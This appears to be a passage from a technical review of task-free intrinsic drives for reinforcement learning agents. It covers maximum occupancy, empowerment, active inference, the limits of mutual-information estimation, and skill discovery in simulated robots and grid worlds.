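The first entropy measures how varied the agent's actions are in its current state. The second, weighted by β, measures how unpredictable the next state is once the action is known. In most experiments β is 0, so only the variety of actions matters.

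The highest possible value satisfies a recursive equation, which links each state to the states that can follow it:

$$V^*(s)=\ln\sum_a\exp\Big(\beta H(S'|s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)V^*(s')\Big)$$

The best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to its term in the sum. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that the equation has only one solution and that an agent can find it by starting from a guess and applying the equation repeatedly.

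Suppose an agent always has four harmless actions, with γ = 0.9 and β = 0. The equation becomes *V* = ln 4 + 0.9*V*, so *V* = ln 4/0.1, or about 13.9 nats. A dead agent has only one action, staying dead, so its value is 0.

Suppose the agent is at the edge of a cliff, where three actions lead back to safety and the fourth is fatal. Each safe action has a weight of *e*<sup>0.9 × 13.86</sup>, or about 262,000, and the fatal one has a weight of 1. The agent therefore steps off about once in 786,000 visits, even though it has no explicit instruction to avoid death. With γ = 0.5, each safe action would have a weight of only 4, and the agent would step off once in 13 visits.

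The same arithmetic can make an agent look as if it has a goal. If three of its actions lead to starvation and one leads to food, it heads for the food almost every time.

### Four rooms, a cat and a pole

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues first tested the principle in a grid of four rooms with food in one corner of each. The agent lost a unit of energy at every step and died when it ran out. For comparison, they trained a second agent with a reward for staying alive and a tiny bonus for food, and made it act at random 45% of the time, a rate at which it still survived about as long as the occupancy agent. The occupancy agent regularly visited all four rooms, while the rewarded agent spent most of its time near one food source. When the occupancy agent was short of energy, it went to the food with almost no variation.

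In a second world, a mouse had to get past a cat to reach its food. The occupancy mouse often lured the cat around an obstacle and then ran to the food, circling clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often. A mouse rewarded for survival did the same, but up to 90% of its circuits were clockwise.

In the third test, the agent controlled a cart with a pole and "died" if the pole tilted more than 36 degrees or the cart reached the end of its track. The occupancy agent swung the pole from side to side across most of the permitted range, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues liken to dancing. The rewarded agent and an agent that maximised empowerment both kept the pole nearly upright.

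### The ant

The hardest test used a simulated four-legged ant with eight motors. The ant died if its torso height left the range from 0.3 to 1.0. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues set the task reward to zero and trained five ants for 3 million steps each with a standard algorithm, soft actor-critic. They then tested the ants in 100 runs.

The ants learned to keep their balance and walk around, and sometimes jumped or spun. For comparison, other ants were rewarded for each step they stayed alive, with enough random actions to match the first group's survival time. These ants stayed much closer to their starting point and spent long periods hardly moving.

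Moreno-Bote and colleagues later contrasted the occupancy ant with one rewarded for its speed to the right, which ended up only running to the right. The contrast is vivid but weak evidence, since the second ant was doing what it was rewarded for. The ant rewarded for survival is a fairer comparison, because its reward did not favour any particular movement.

In another experiment, the ant also had to eat. It started with enough energy for 200 steps and could refuel at a nearby food source. The ants that maximized occupancy headed straight for the food, reached it sooner than the ants rewarded for survival, and then wandered off in various directions.

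### How much the terminal states decide

A terminal state ends the agent's activity, such as starving or falling over. In the ant experiment with β = 0, the ant's score depends only on how random its motor commands are. If it could never die, its best policy would be to send completely random commands forever. It learned more than that because random commands would eventually have pushed its torso out of the permitted range, which is a terminal state. Its travels are probably a by-product of sending the most varied commands that its body can take without falling.

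The designer's limits on torso height affect how the ant behaves. A lower maximum would rule out jumping, and without any limits the ant would have no reason to stay on its feet. A rule about torso height also depends on what a sensor channel represents. Moreno-Bote and colleagues would accept such a rule, but it would not meet Oudeyer and Kaplan's stricter definition of intrinsic motivation.

Whether a value of zero makes death worse than staying alive also depends on the units of the motor commands, because the entropy of a continuous command can be negative. A uniformly random command between −1 and 1 has an entropy of ln 2, so eight motors give at most 5.5 nats per step. If the designer recorded the same commands on a scale from −0.25 to 0.25, the maximum would be −5.5 nats. Every step alive would then lower the ant's score, and its best policy would be to fall over immediately. DIAYN's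 reward had a similar problem, which a constant term solved.

Kiefer (2025) raises a more philosophical objection in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*. A decaying body is physically in a high-entropy state, so an agent that values varied states should find death attractive unless the designer has already drawn a line between the agent and its surroundings. This problem arises only when β is above zero, but even when β is zero, the designer has to decide that a dead agent has no actions.

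### Comparison with the ordinary entropy bonus

Many reinforcement learning algorithms already add an entropy bonus to the task reward, so that the agent keeps trying different actions. Soft actor-critic, for example, maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(r_t+\alpha H(A|s_t)\big)\Big]$$

where α is the weight of the bonus. If the task reward *r*<sub>t</sub> is always zero, this is the maximum occupancy principle with β = 0, as Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge. The ant is thus an ordinary maximum-entropy agent without a task.

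They argue that the interpretation still matters, because goal-directed behaviour can appear without a reward for any goal. In the four-room world, an agent with a small energy store had to eat often, and one with a large store mostly ignored the food. When they varied the weight of the entropy bonus for an agent rewarded for eating, it showed a similar range of behaviour.

However, the entropy term contains something close to a reward for survival. If |*A*| is the number of available actions, then

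$$H(A|s)=\ln|A|-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\text{uniform})$$

With four actions, the agent in effect receives a reward of 1.39 nats for each step it stays alive, minus a penalty for acting less than completely at random. When Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues removed the reward for staying alive, the agent had no preference between living and dying, acted at random and soon died.

The occupancy agents varied their actions when they were safe and became predictable when they were in danger, whereas the rewarded agents they were compared with chose random actions at a fixed rate in both situations. A closer comparison would have been an agent with both a survival reward and an ordinary entropy bonus. As the weight of the bonus increased, that agent's behaviour would approach the occupancy agent's.

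The principle differs from the usual bonus when β is not zero. In one experiment, an agent could open or close a fence that confined a randomly moving pet. The fence was open about half the time with β = 0 and almost all the time with β = 1, because a free pet makes the next state less predictable. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism, though the agent would value any other source of unpredictability just as much.

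### Why entropy adds up over time

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues derive their use of entropy from three conditions. A rarer path must bring a larger gain, the gain must change smoothly with the path's probability, and the expected gain of a whole path must equal the sum of the expected gains of its parts. They prove that entropy is the only measure that meets all three. The third condition, additivity, makes the recursive equation possible.

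Mutual information is not additive in this sense, as a version of their example shows. An agent's forced first move takes it to one of two rooms with equal probability. In the first room it pulls one of two levers at random, and in the second it pulls the only lever, but none of the levers has any effect.

The path has 1.5 bits of entropy, 1 bit from the room and an average of 0.5 bits from the lever. The mutual information between actions and resulting states is zero at each step, because the first move is forced and the levers have no effect. Over the whole path, however, it is 1 bit, because knowing the room reduces the uncertainty about the lever from 1.5 bits to 0.5. This bit comes from the agent's reaction to the room, not from control over it.

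Moreno-Bote and colleagues regard additivity as a form of rationality, since an additive measure treats every moment alike and needs no arbitrary time limit. Additivity is also convenient for planning. But mutual information is additive too if each step is conditioned on everything before it, which is how Joseph and colleagues scored sequences of observations for information gain. An agent can also treat the empowerment of each state as a reward and sum these rewards, as Ji and colleagues' agents did in Crafter. Additivity is therefore a good reason to prefer entropy when computation is limited, but only a weak reason to think that entropy drives animals.

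### The free energy principle and the dark room

The free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, starts from almost the opposite idea. It holds that living things persist by avoiding surprising observations. The surprise of an observation *o* is again −ln *p*(*o*), but *p* now describes what the organism expects to observe when all is well, such as a normal body temperature. Surprise is hard to calculate, so the organism minimises an upper bound on it, called free energy. Active inference applies the principle to planning. In the form Kiefer uses, the agent prefers actions with a low expected free energy,

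$$G=\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln p(o)\big]-\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(s|o)\,\|\,q(s)\big)\Big]$$

where *q* stands for its beliefs about the hidden state *s* of the world. The first term is expected surprise, and the second is the information the agent expects to gain about that state.

A well-known objection is that an agent minimising surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing unexpected happens in it. Defenders reply that an animal expects to be fed and warm, so hunger would soon make the room surprising. They add that the second term gives the agent a reason to explore what it does not know. Moreno-Bote and colleagues describe a more difficult version in which the room contains food, water and shelter. The first reply no longer applies to this room, and the second applies only while the agent still has something to learn.

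Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, compared the theories in a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners. Food came and went at random, and an agent could check a source only by visiting it. An active inference agent that always chose its best action settled beside one source, where it could eat and resolve its uncertainty. An empowerment agent did much the same, but it looked only five steps ahead and the other source was eight steps away.

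They also made active inference agents choose more randomly. At the setting where the two agents were most similar in the variety of their actions and lived about equally long, the occupancy agent travelled between the two sources 13.3 times per thousand steps, compared with 3.8 for the active inference agent. The active inference agent covered the grid less evenly than the occupancy agent at every setting they tried.

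Mylonas and Moreno-Bote suggest why this might not hold elsewhere. All the uncertainty in their grid was at the food sources, so an agent seeking information had no reason to visit other cells. In a world with many unknowns, they expect active inference to explore broadly. The result also depends on how death is valued. They set its value to zero for the occupancy agent, but for active inference the designer must choose a penalty, which affects how cautious the agent is.

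### One family of drives

In their January 2026 review, Moreno-Bote and colleagues argue that the main information-based drives are all variations on path entropy. Most of them differ in the weight β on the unpredictability of the next state:

| Drive | Weight β | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum occupancy | Zero or positive | None |
| Empowerment | Negative, so predictable outcomes are better | None |
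| Information gain | Large and positive | The "state" is what the agent believes |
| Free energy principle | Large and positive | No action entropy, and a penalty for straying from preferred states |

This helps show what the drives have in common, but some of the matches are only approximate. Suppose an agent has four buttons that do nothing. Its empowerment is zero, because empowerment rewards having many effects and the agent's choice has none. The approximation in the table still gives the agent the full 2 bits for pressing the buttons at random, because the outcome is perfectly predictable and path entropy rewards having many actions, even if they all lead to the same result.

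Researchers also disagree about how different maximum occupancy and active inference are. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that the best policy under expected free energy always takes the same action in a given state, except when actions are tied. Kiefer replies that fuller versions of active inference also reward varied policies. On this view, the main difference is that active inference explicitly specifies what the agent must do to stay alive, while maximum occupancy leaves this to the terminal states. *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process* (2026) describes expected free energy as a cost minus the entropy of the states the agent reaches at each step. In that version an agent may do better by varying its actions, so the disagreement is partly about which formula counts as active inference.

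### Variety, knowledge and skill

Path entropy measures variety one step at a time, so maximizing it does not guarantee that an agent will go far. Belikov points out that an agent can stay in a small area as long as it has many states there to switch between. An agent that moves at random among four cells gets 2 bits of action entropy per step, while one that always moves in the same direction around a ring of 100 cells gets none, although it visits 25 times as many cells.

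State-entropy exploration, which Elad Hazan and colleagues studied in 2019, would favour the second agent. It maximises

$$H(d^\pi)=-\sum_s d^\pi(s)\ln d^\pi(s)$$

where *d*<sup>π</sup>(*s*) is the share of time the agent spends in state *s*. The ring gives 6.6 bits and the four cells give 2. *Enhancing Diversity in Parallel Agents* (2025) extends the method to several agents that explore separate copies of a world. The drawback is that the reward for visiting a state depends on how often the agent goes there overall, so the simple recursive equation no longer applies.

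Neither kind of variety is the same as learning. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) constructs small worlds in which one action reveals an unknown fact about how the world works and other actions do not. In a five-state world, an agent that maximised occupancy with β = 1 chose the informative action only a third of the time. In a three-state world, an agent that maximised state entropy went to a random, uninformative state and stayed there.

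The recursive equation suggests where the one-third figure comes from. Suppose one action has a certain outcome, the other leads to one of two states at random, and the future is equally good after either action. Their weights are then *e*<sup>0</sup> = 1 and *e*<sup>ln 2</sup> = 2, so the agent chooses the certain action one third of the time. Moreno-Bote and colleagues recognise this attraction to randomness and describe a gambler who plays an enormous roulette wheel forever because it offers so many bets. In the four-room world, a far-sighted agent avoided a room that moved it at random, but only because it could not reliably find food there.

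The ant learned a physical skill, because staying upright while sending varied commands to eight motors is difficult. Its trained network stores that skill, whereas the ring robot driven by predictive information stopped rolling when its learning stopped. But walking, turning and jumping are all parts of one random policy. Unlike a robot trained with DIAYN, the ant has no code that selects one of them, so neither a user nor a second policy could make it turn left on command.

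The experiments also did not test whether the ant's abilities help with later tasks. The ants that looked for food had extra inputs for their energy and the food's position, so their success does not show that the original ants' skills transferred. A direct test would give a trained ant a new task and compare its performance with an untrained ant's, as Schneider and colleagues did for empowerment in a grid world.

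## What limits these drives in larger bodies and worlds

A drive without a task would be most useful for a robot with many joints in a world full of objects, because nobody can write a reward for everything such a robot might need to do. Most experiments so far have used simpler bodies or simpler worlds:

| Project | Degrees of freedom | Experience | What people chose | Did behaviour keep growing? |
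|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martius and colleagues, ring and humanoid | 18 and 17 joints | 10 and 40 simulated minutes per run | Joint sensors only, a two-step window | New patterns replaced old ones, but the robots did not store them |
| Zahedi and colleagues, trapped hexapod | 12 motors | 5,000 to 35,000 updates, with 25-second episodes | A task reward and the weight on the drive | Faster at first, but no better in the end |
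| Salge and colleagues, block world | 12 actions | 1,000 turns | An exact model, position as the only sensor, a 15-step horizon | Levelled off after about 700 turns in a typical run |
| Sharma and colleagues, D'Kitty | 12 motors | About 300,000 samples in 20 hours | Horizontal position as the thing to vary, a tilt limit | Grew into walking in several directions with two gaits |
| Ji and colleagues, Crafter | 17 actions | A billion counted steps | The inventory as the only thing that counts | Rose to 7 or 8 of 22 achievements |
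| *The Geometry of Empowerment*, grid with a key | 25 cells | None, since the agent had the exact rules | The rules and the horizon | The agent fetched the key, then settled in the centre |
| Oudeyer and colleagues, AIBO | Up to 5 numbers per action | Several hours per run | Ready-made bites and swings, three yes-or-no sensors | Grew from looking to aimed biting and bashing |
| Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, ant | 8 motors | 3 million steps | Limits on torso height, the weights on action and state variety | Kept moving, but with a single random policy |

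None of these experiments controlled more than 18 motorised joints. The simulated bodies with hundreds of muscles all had a task reward as well, and Crafter, the largest world in the table, has 17 discrete actions in place of a body. The amount of experience also varies. The humanoid had about 120,000 sensor readings per run, while the Crafter agent had a billion steps. The table therefore cannot show how well any one drive scales. To find out, researchers would have to run the same drive on bodies with progressively more joints.

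The last two columns show that in every project, people decided what the drive could measure, what the agent knew or what ended its activity. No project showed behaviour that kept growing more complex indefinitely, though some experiments may have been too short. This is partly because information is hard to measure, most of what a robot can control is trivial, and few methods let new skills build on old ones.

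### Measuring information from samples

An agent has to estimate mutual information from a limited number of samples. A cautious method reports a lower bound, a value that almost never exceeds the true one. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that no such method can report large values, however clever it is. Suppose a method's estimate *B* stays at or below the true mutual information at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution of the data. With *N* independent samples, where *N* is at least 50, there is then at least a 96% chance that

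$$B\le 2\ln N+5\ \text{nats}$$

A thousand samples can therefore support an estimate of at most 18.8 nats, a million at most 32.6 and a billion at most 46.4.

These limits are low for a robot with many joints. Suppose each of 17 joints moves independently, each sensor distinguishes 100 equally common positions, and the current reading fully determines the next. The mutual information between successive readings is then 17 ln 100, or about 78 nats. To guarantee that the mutual information is that high, a method would need at least 8 × 10<sup>15</sup> samples, or about 5 million years of readings at 50 per second. Each additional joint multiplies the minimum number of samples by ten. A real robot's successive readings are also not independent, which makes the problem worse.

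The proof relies on the fact that a small sample shows little about rare outcomes. Suppose a thousand draws produce a thousand different outcomes. They could come from a distribution with infinitely many outcomes or from one with 100 million equally likely outcomes, since a thousand draws from the latter would rarely include a repeat. The entropy of the second distribution is only 18.4 nats, so a method that must avoid overestimating the entropy of any distribution cannot return a higher value from this sample. A similar limit applies to mutual information between discrete variables, which never exceeds the entropy of either one. McAllester and Stratos extend the argument to continuous variables by dividing them into bins.

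Their result contradicted a theorem that MINE, a popular neural estimator, can give accurate estimates from a manageable number of samples. They traced the disagreement to an error in the theorem's proof.

The limit applies only to methods that assume nothing about the data. The 2013 predictive-information rule and the faster calculations of empowerment can handle large values because they assume, for example, that movements are nearly linear over a short time. The accuracy of these values depends on how well the assumptions hold.

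McAllester and Stratos suggest instead estimating the two entropies in the definition of mutual information separately and subtracting one from the other. Each estimate is an upper bound, so the difference is not a bound in either direction. On their synthetic data, where they knew the true mutual information, this estimate was more accurate than existing lower bounds. A drive could use such an estimate, which only has to rank behaviours correctly and does not need to be a bound. But a learning algorithm may then find behaviours for which the estimate is too high.

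### The ceiling on contrastive estimates

Contrastive methods have a stricter limit. A classifier sees what the agent did and has to pick the right skill code from *K* candidates. If it gives the right code a probability *p*, the estimate of mutual information is

$$\hat I=\ln K+\mathbb{E}[\ln p]\le \ln K$$

because the logarithm of a probability is never positive. With the 1,024 candidates that Ji and colleagues used to score skills, the estimate cannot exceed 6.93 nats, or exactly 10 bits.

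Suppose an agent can reliably bring about 1,024 different outcomes from one state and a million from another. The true values are 10 bits and about 20 bits, but a perfect classifier with 1,024 candidates would give 10 bits for both, so the agent would have no reason to prefer the second state. Each additional bit requires twice as many candidates, so measuring 20 bits would take more than a million.

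The ceiling matters only when the classifier is almost always right, and nothing suggests that it limited the agents in Crafter. A more immediate problem is that an agent can behave in dull ways even when the estimate is high. Ji and colleagues therefore also tracked outside measures, such as the ant's distance from the ball. They would have needed these even with a perfect estimator, because a robot can have a lot of control over something unimportant.

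### Deciding what counts

A robot might be able to put a cup in any of four places or stop a fan at any of 1,024 angles. Choosing a place for the cup carries 2 bits and choosing an angle for the fan carries 10, so a drive for control favours the fan. Mutual information depends only on how well the outcomes can be told apart, so a bit about a fan blade counts as much as a bit about a cup. The same problem arose when useless switches gave a person high empowerment and when still poses earned robots full reward for skill.

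Learning useful skills through these drives probably gets harder as bodies become more complex. In *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery*, Rho, Trinh and colleagues (2025) point out that the number of possible movements grows exponentially with the number of joints, while the useful share remains small. They used DIAYN and METRA to train a simulated humanoid with 69 action dimensions. With METRA, its arms, legs, torso and head moved independently and arbitrarily. Such behaviour can be very diverse, but it is hard to think of a task that needs it.

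Researchers usually deal with this by limiting the drive's inputs. Ji and colleagues do so explicitly to stop the agent from gaining empowerment over "controllable but meaningless variables", although the policy still receives the agent's full observations.

*CIM* (2022) describes similar choices in two earlier methods that rewarded varied states. One reduced an ant's 29 state variables to seven numbers, two for its horizontal position and five random combinations of other variables. The other also used seven numbers, which gave the position and orientation of the ant's torso. For a humanoid with 376 state variables, this second method used 24 numbers, which gave the body's position, orientation and all the joint angles.

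*CIM* calls these choices task-agnostic and argues that they make exploration inefficient when task rewards are rare. Its own method uses knowledge of the task to choose what to vary. But the earlier choices were not entirely neutral either. A designer who includes torso position encourages the agent to learn to travel, much as Sharma and colleagues did with D'Kitty. In practice, the approaches differ in whether the designer has in mind one task or a broad family of them, such as all tasks that involve moving around.

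A formula based only on probabilities cannot be used to determine which information matters. That has to come from another source, especially for a robot whose camera supplies far more detail than it needs.

### Skills that build on earlier skills

Open-ended learning also requires an agent to build on what it has learned. In their history of the idea, Sigaud and colleagues quote early work on developmental robots that described mental development as "an open-ended cumulative process". They also cite Baldassarre's 2011 argument that only intrinsic motivations have the potential to produce open-ended learning machines. Even if he is right, intrinsic motivation may not be enough, because the agent also needs a way to keep and reuse what it has learned.

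The predictive-information rule that Martius and colleagues tested on their humanoid had no such memory. Skill discovery improves on this because each code selects a behaviour. But most methods train all the codes together in a single world, and the score depends on how well the current skills can be told apart. It does not reward using one skill as part of another.

Cathomen and colleagues trained a robot that could combine skills, but only because a user had divided its state into parts beforehand. Choosing a value for each part gives many combinations but does not add new parts.

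Crafter provides better evidence, since making a tool there takes several steps and the agent learned them without a reward for any of them. But the game's designers had decided which steps depend on which, and the world's rules never changed. The experiment did not test whether the agent could use its skills in a different game or whether they would help it learn that game faster.

Belikov argues that improving a single drive may not be enough. He proposes combining drives that have different weaknesses, and adding memory, communication and learning at several time scales. He also proposes making resources scarce, so that an agent cannot stay indefinitely in a state that its drive favours. For example, an agent that settles in the centre of a grid would have to leave when its energy ran low. Belikov plans to test this, along with networks of agents that each have their own drive, and an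 agent that develops motor skills before it pursues goals.

Scarcity would keep an agent moving, but it would not necessarily make its behaviour more complex. The agent might alternate between the centre and the nearest food. Designers would also have to decide where to place resources, and that choice affects which skills are worth having.

### Human movements as a guide

Rho and colleagues started with examples of sensible movement, using 20 recordings of people walking, running, sidestepping, moving backwards and punching. They trained their 69-dimensional humanoid in two stages.

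In the first stage, a network learns to turn each frame of a recording into a direction in an abstract space. Frames from the same recording should point the same way, and frames from different recordings should point in different ways. In the second stage, the humanoid learns with the DIAYN reward, which now takes the form

$$r(s,z)=c+\kappa\,\mu(s)^{\top}z$$

where *z* is the skill code, μ(*s*) is the direction for the current state, and *c* and κ are constants. If *z* is the direction of a recorded walk, the robot earns the most by matching that walk. In 70% of the training environments, the robot practises such imitation. In the rest it receives a random code and explores the space between and around the recordings.

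The new method matched the character of recorded running much more closely than skill discovery alone. On a measure where 0 is a perfect match, it scored 9.4, compared with 132 for DIAYN and 140 for METRA. The humanoid also learned to turn at various angles while sidestepping or running backwards, although none of the recordings of those styles included a turn. It could then reach randomly placed goals in a 20-by-20-metre arena while moving sideways or backwards. Three methods based mainly on imitation did not keep to the requested style consistently.

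DIAYN worked better for this purpose than METRA, although METRA was designed to avoid DIAYN's still poses. METRA rewards the distance between the first and last states. After a full step, a walking robot is back in nearly the same pose, so if the state describes only the pose, the reward is close to zero. Adding the robot's position to the state restores the reward, but the robot then learns only to travel in different directions.

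With this approach, the agent searches for variations on behaviour that people have already selected, rather than discovering useful movement entirely from its own experience. That may be acceptable for a humanoid, since recordings of people are plentiful, but a robot with an unusual body would have no such library. The method has also not solved accumulation. Rho and colleagues list combinations such as walking while punching as future work.

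### Language models as judges

A language model trained on what people have written about the world could be used to identify interesting situations. Motif (2023) learns an intrinsic reward from a language model's preferences and gives that reward to the agent. This could in principle make a robot treat a cup as more important than the angle of a fan.

In *What Is Worth Representing?*, Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026) tested Motif in BabyAI grid worlds, which contain doors, keys and other objects, and in grid worlds resembling the video game Zelda. Without an explicit description of the task, the language model's preferences were right 50.2% of the time, no better than chance, so the reward learned from them carried no useful signal. In worlds held out for testing, Motif's agents succeeded 12% of the time in BabyAI and 18% in the Zelda-like worlds.

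Researchers proposing a different method made this comparison in two simple settings, so it does not show that language models are poor judges in general. A stronger model or a better prompt might do well. But if the judge needs to know the task, its reward depends on the task. Even if it needs no task description, its reward would still reflect human ideas of what is interesting.

Language models may also give guidance that is too high-level to control movement in detail. Rho and colleagues note that earlier methods that used language models or videos to guide skill discovery still struggle with complex bodies for this reason. An instruction such as "walk like a person" does not specify how to coordinate 69 numbers at each step.

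### Curiosity through in-context learning

To measure information gain, or how much an observation improves its world model, an agent normally has to retrain the model, perhaps at every step. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using a sequence model already trained on many simulated worlds. When the sequence model receives a record of what has happened in a new world, its predictions improve without any change to its weights, an ability called in-context learning.

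Their reward for an observation *s*<sub>t</sub> compares predictions of everything that follows with and without it:

$$r_t=\sum_{t'=t+1}^{T}\Big[\ln\rho(s_{t'}|h_{t'})-\ln\rho(s_{t'}|h_{t'\setminus t})\Big]$$

Here ρ is the model's prediction, *h*<sub>t′</sub> is the record up to that point, and *h*<sub>t′∖t</sub> is the same record with *s*<sub>t</sub> hidden. An observation earns a high reward if it makes later observations easier to predict.

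An observation can help with prediction without revealing anything new about how the world works. Suppose a robot already knows exactly how often it slips. Seeing where it landed still helps it predict its next position, so the observation earns a reward. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that, over a finite period, no reward calculated from such predictions equals the true information gain in every world where actions have lasting effects.

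If each trial is independent of the last once the rules are known, the extra reward disappears and the average reward approaches the true information gain as the sequence gets longer. The researchers tested three such problems: measuring an unknown function at points with different amounts of noise, breaking a colour code in the game Mastermind, and working out how potions transform stones. With noise, agents that sought surprise did worse than agents that acted at random, while agents with the new reward still learned well.

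The problem is harder for an embodied agent, because each action changes where the next one starts. None of the experiments involved a robot. The method also requires a designer to choose the simulated worlds for training, which determine what the agent treats as possible. The drive is therefore tied to a family of worlds, though not to any one task. The model's limited context is another problem for an agent that learns over a long life. Elmoznino and colleagues note that predictions improve less and less as the record grows, so the agent might have to update its weights periodically after all.

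### Learning which concepts to keep

Dai and colleagues address relevance and accumulation together. Their agent builds a model of each world from concepts such as "holding" or "unlocked", and keeps the most useful ones in a library for later worlds. They call their drive representational empowerment. It measures how much the agent's possible edits to its own concepts can change what it will be able to represent:

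$$\max_{p(U)} I(U;Z_T\,|\,Z_0=z)$$

where *U* is a sequence of edits, such as adding or removing a concept, and *Z* is the agent's current model and library. In other words, edits take the place of actions in the usual definition of empowerment.

Taken literally, this measure has the usual problem with trivial differences, since two sets of concepts may differ in wording but lead to the same behaviour. The researchers therefore count only differences that affect which goals the agent can achieve. For large problems, they estimate the value of a new concept σ as

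$$\hat V(\sigma)=q\sum_g\big[p(g|M\cup\{\sigma\})-p(g|M)\big]-\lambda c$$

Here *q* is the estimated chance that the concept is valid, *M* is the current model, and *p*(*g*) is how often the agent achieves a test goal *g*. The penalty λ*c* discourages a large library. Suppose *q* is 0.9 and the penalty is 0.3. A concept that raises success from 0 to 80% on two goals has a value of 0.9 × 1.6 − 0.3, or 1.14, so the agent keeps it. One that raises success by 20 percentage points on a single goal has a value of −0.12, so the agent drops it.

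In one experiment, simulated agents had to work out cause and effect among variables they could observe in coarse, medium or fine detail. When they used the new measure to choose the level of detail, their accuracy on new problems was 0.70, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.43 when they used information gain. Ordinary empowerment was always highest at the finest level of detail, even when that level was noisy, because finer readings distinguish more states. In a related study with 70 people, the new measure predicted their choice of detail better than the alternatives did.

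The strongest evidence about accumulation comes from two kinds of grid world, BabyAI and Zelda. A language model proposed concepts and goals, and the agent decided which concepts to keep. It kept general ones, such as getting a key before going on, and discarded ones tied to a particular location. In new worlds, it succeeded 47% of the time in BabyAI and 48% in Zelda, compared with only 3% and 6% for a version that kept every reliable concept. Choosing which concepts to keep therefore mattered more than having many, although each result is an average of only three runs.

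The agents in these worlds don't have complex bodies, and Dai and colleagues call their results preliminary. Their drive is also less independent of tasks, because it values a concept by the goals it helps the agent achieve. This was a problem in one test, where the agent had to put two pairs of objects next to each other and every method succeeded less than 15% of the time. The language model had never proposed a training goal that involved a relation between two objects, so even when it suggested the concept "next to", the agent had no goal that the concept would help it achieve.
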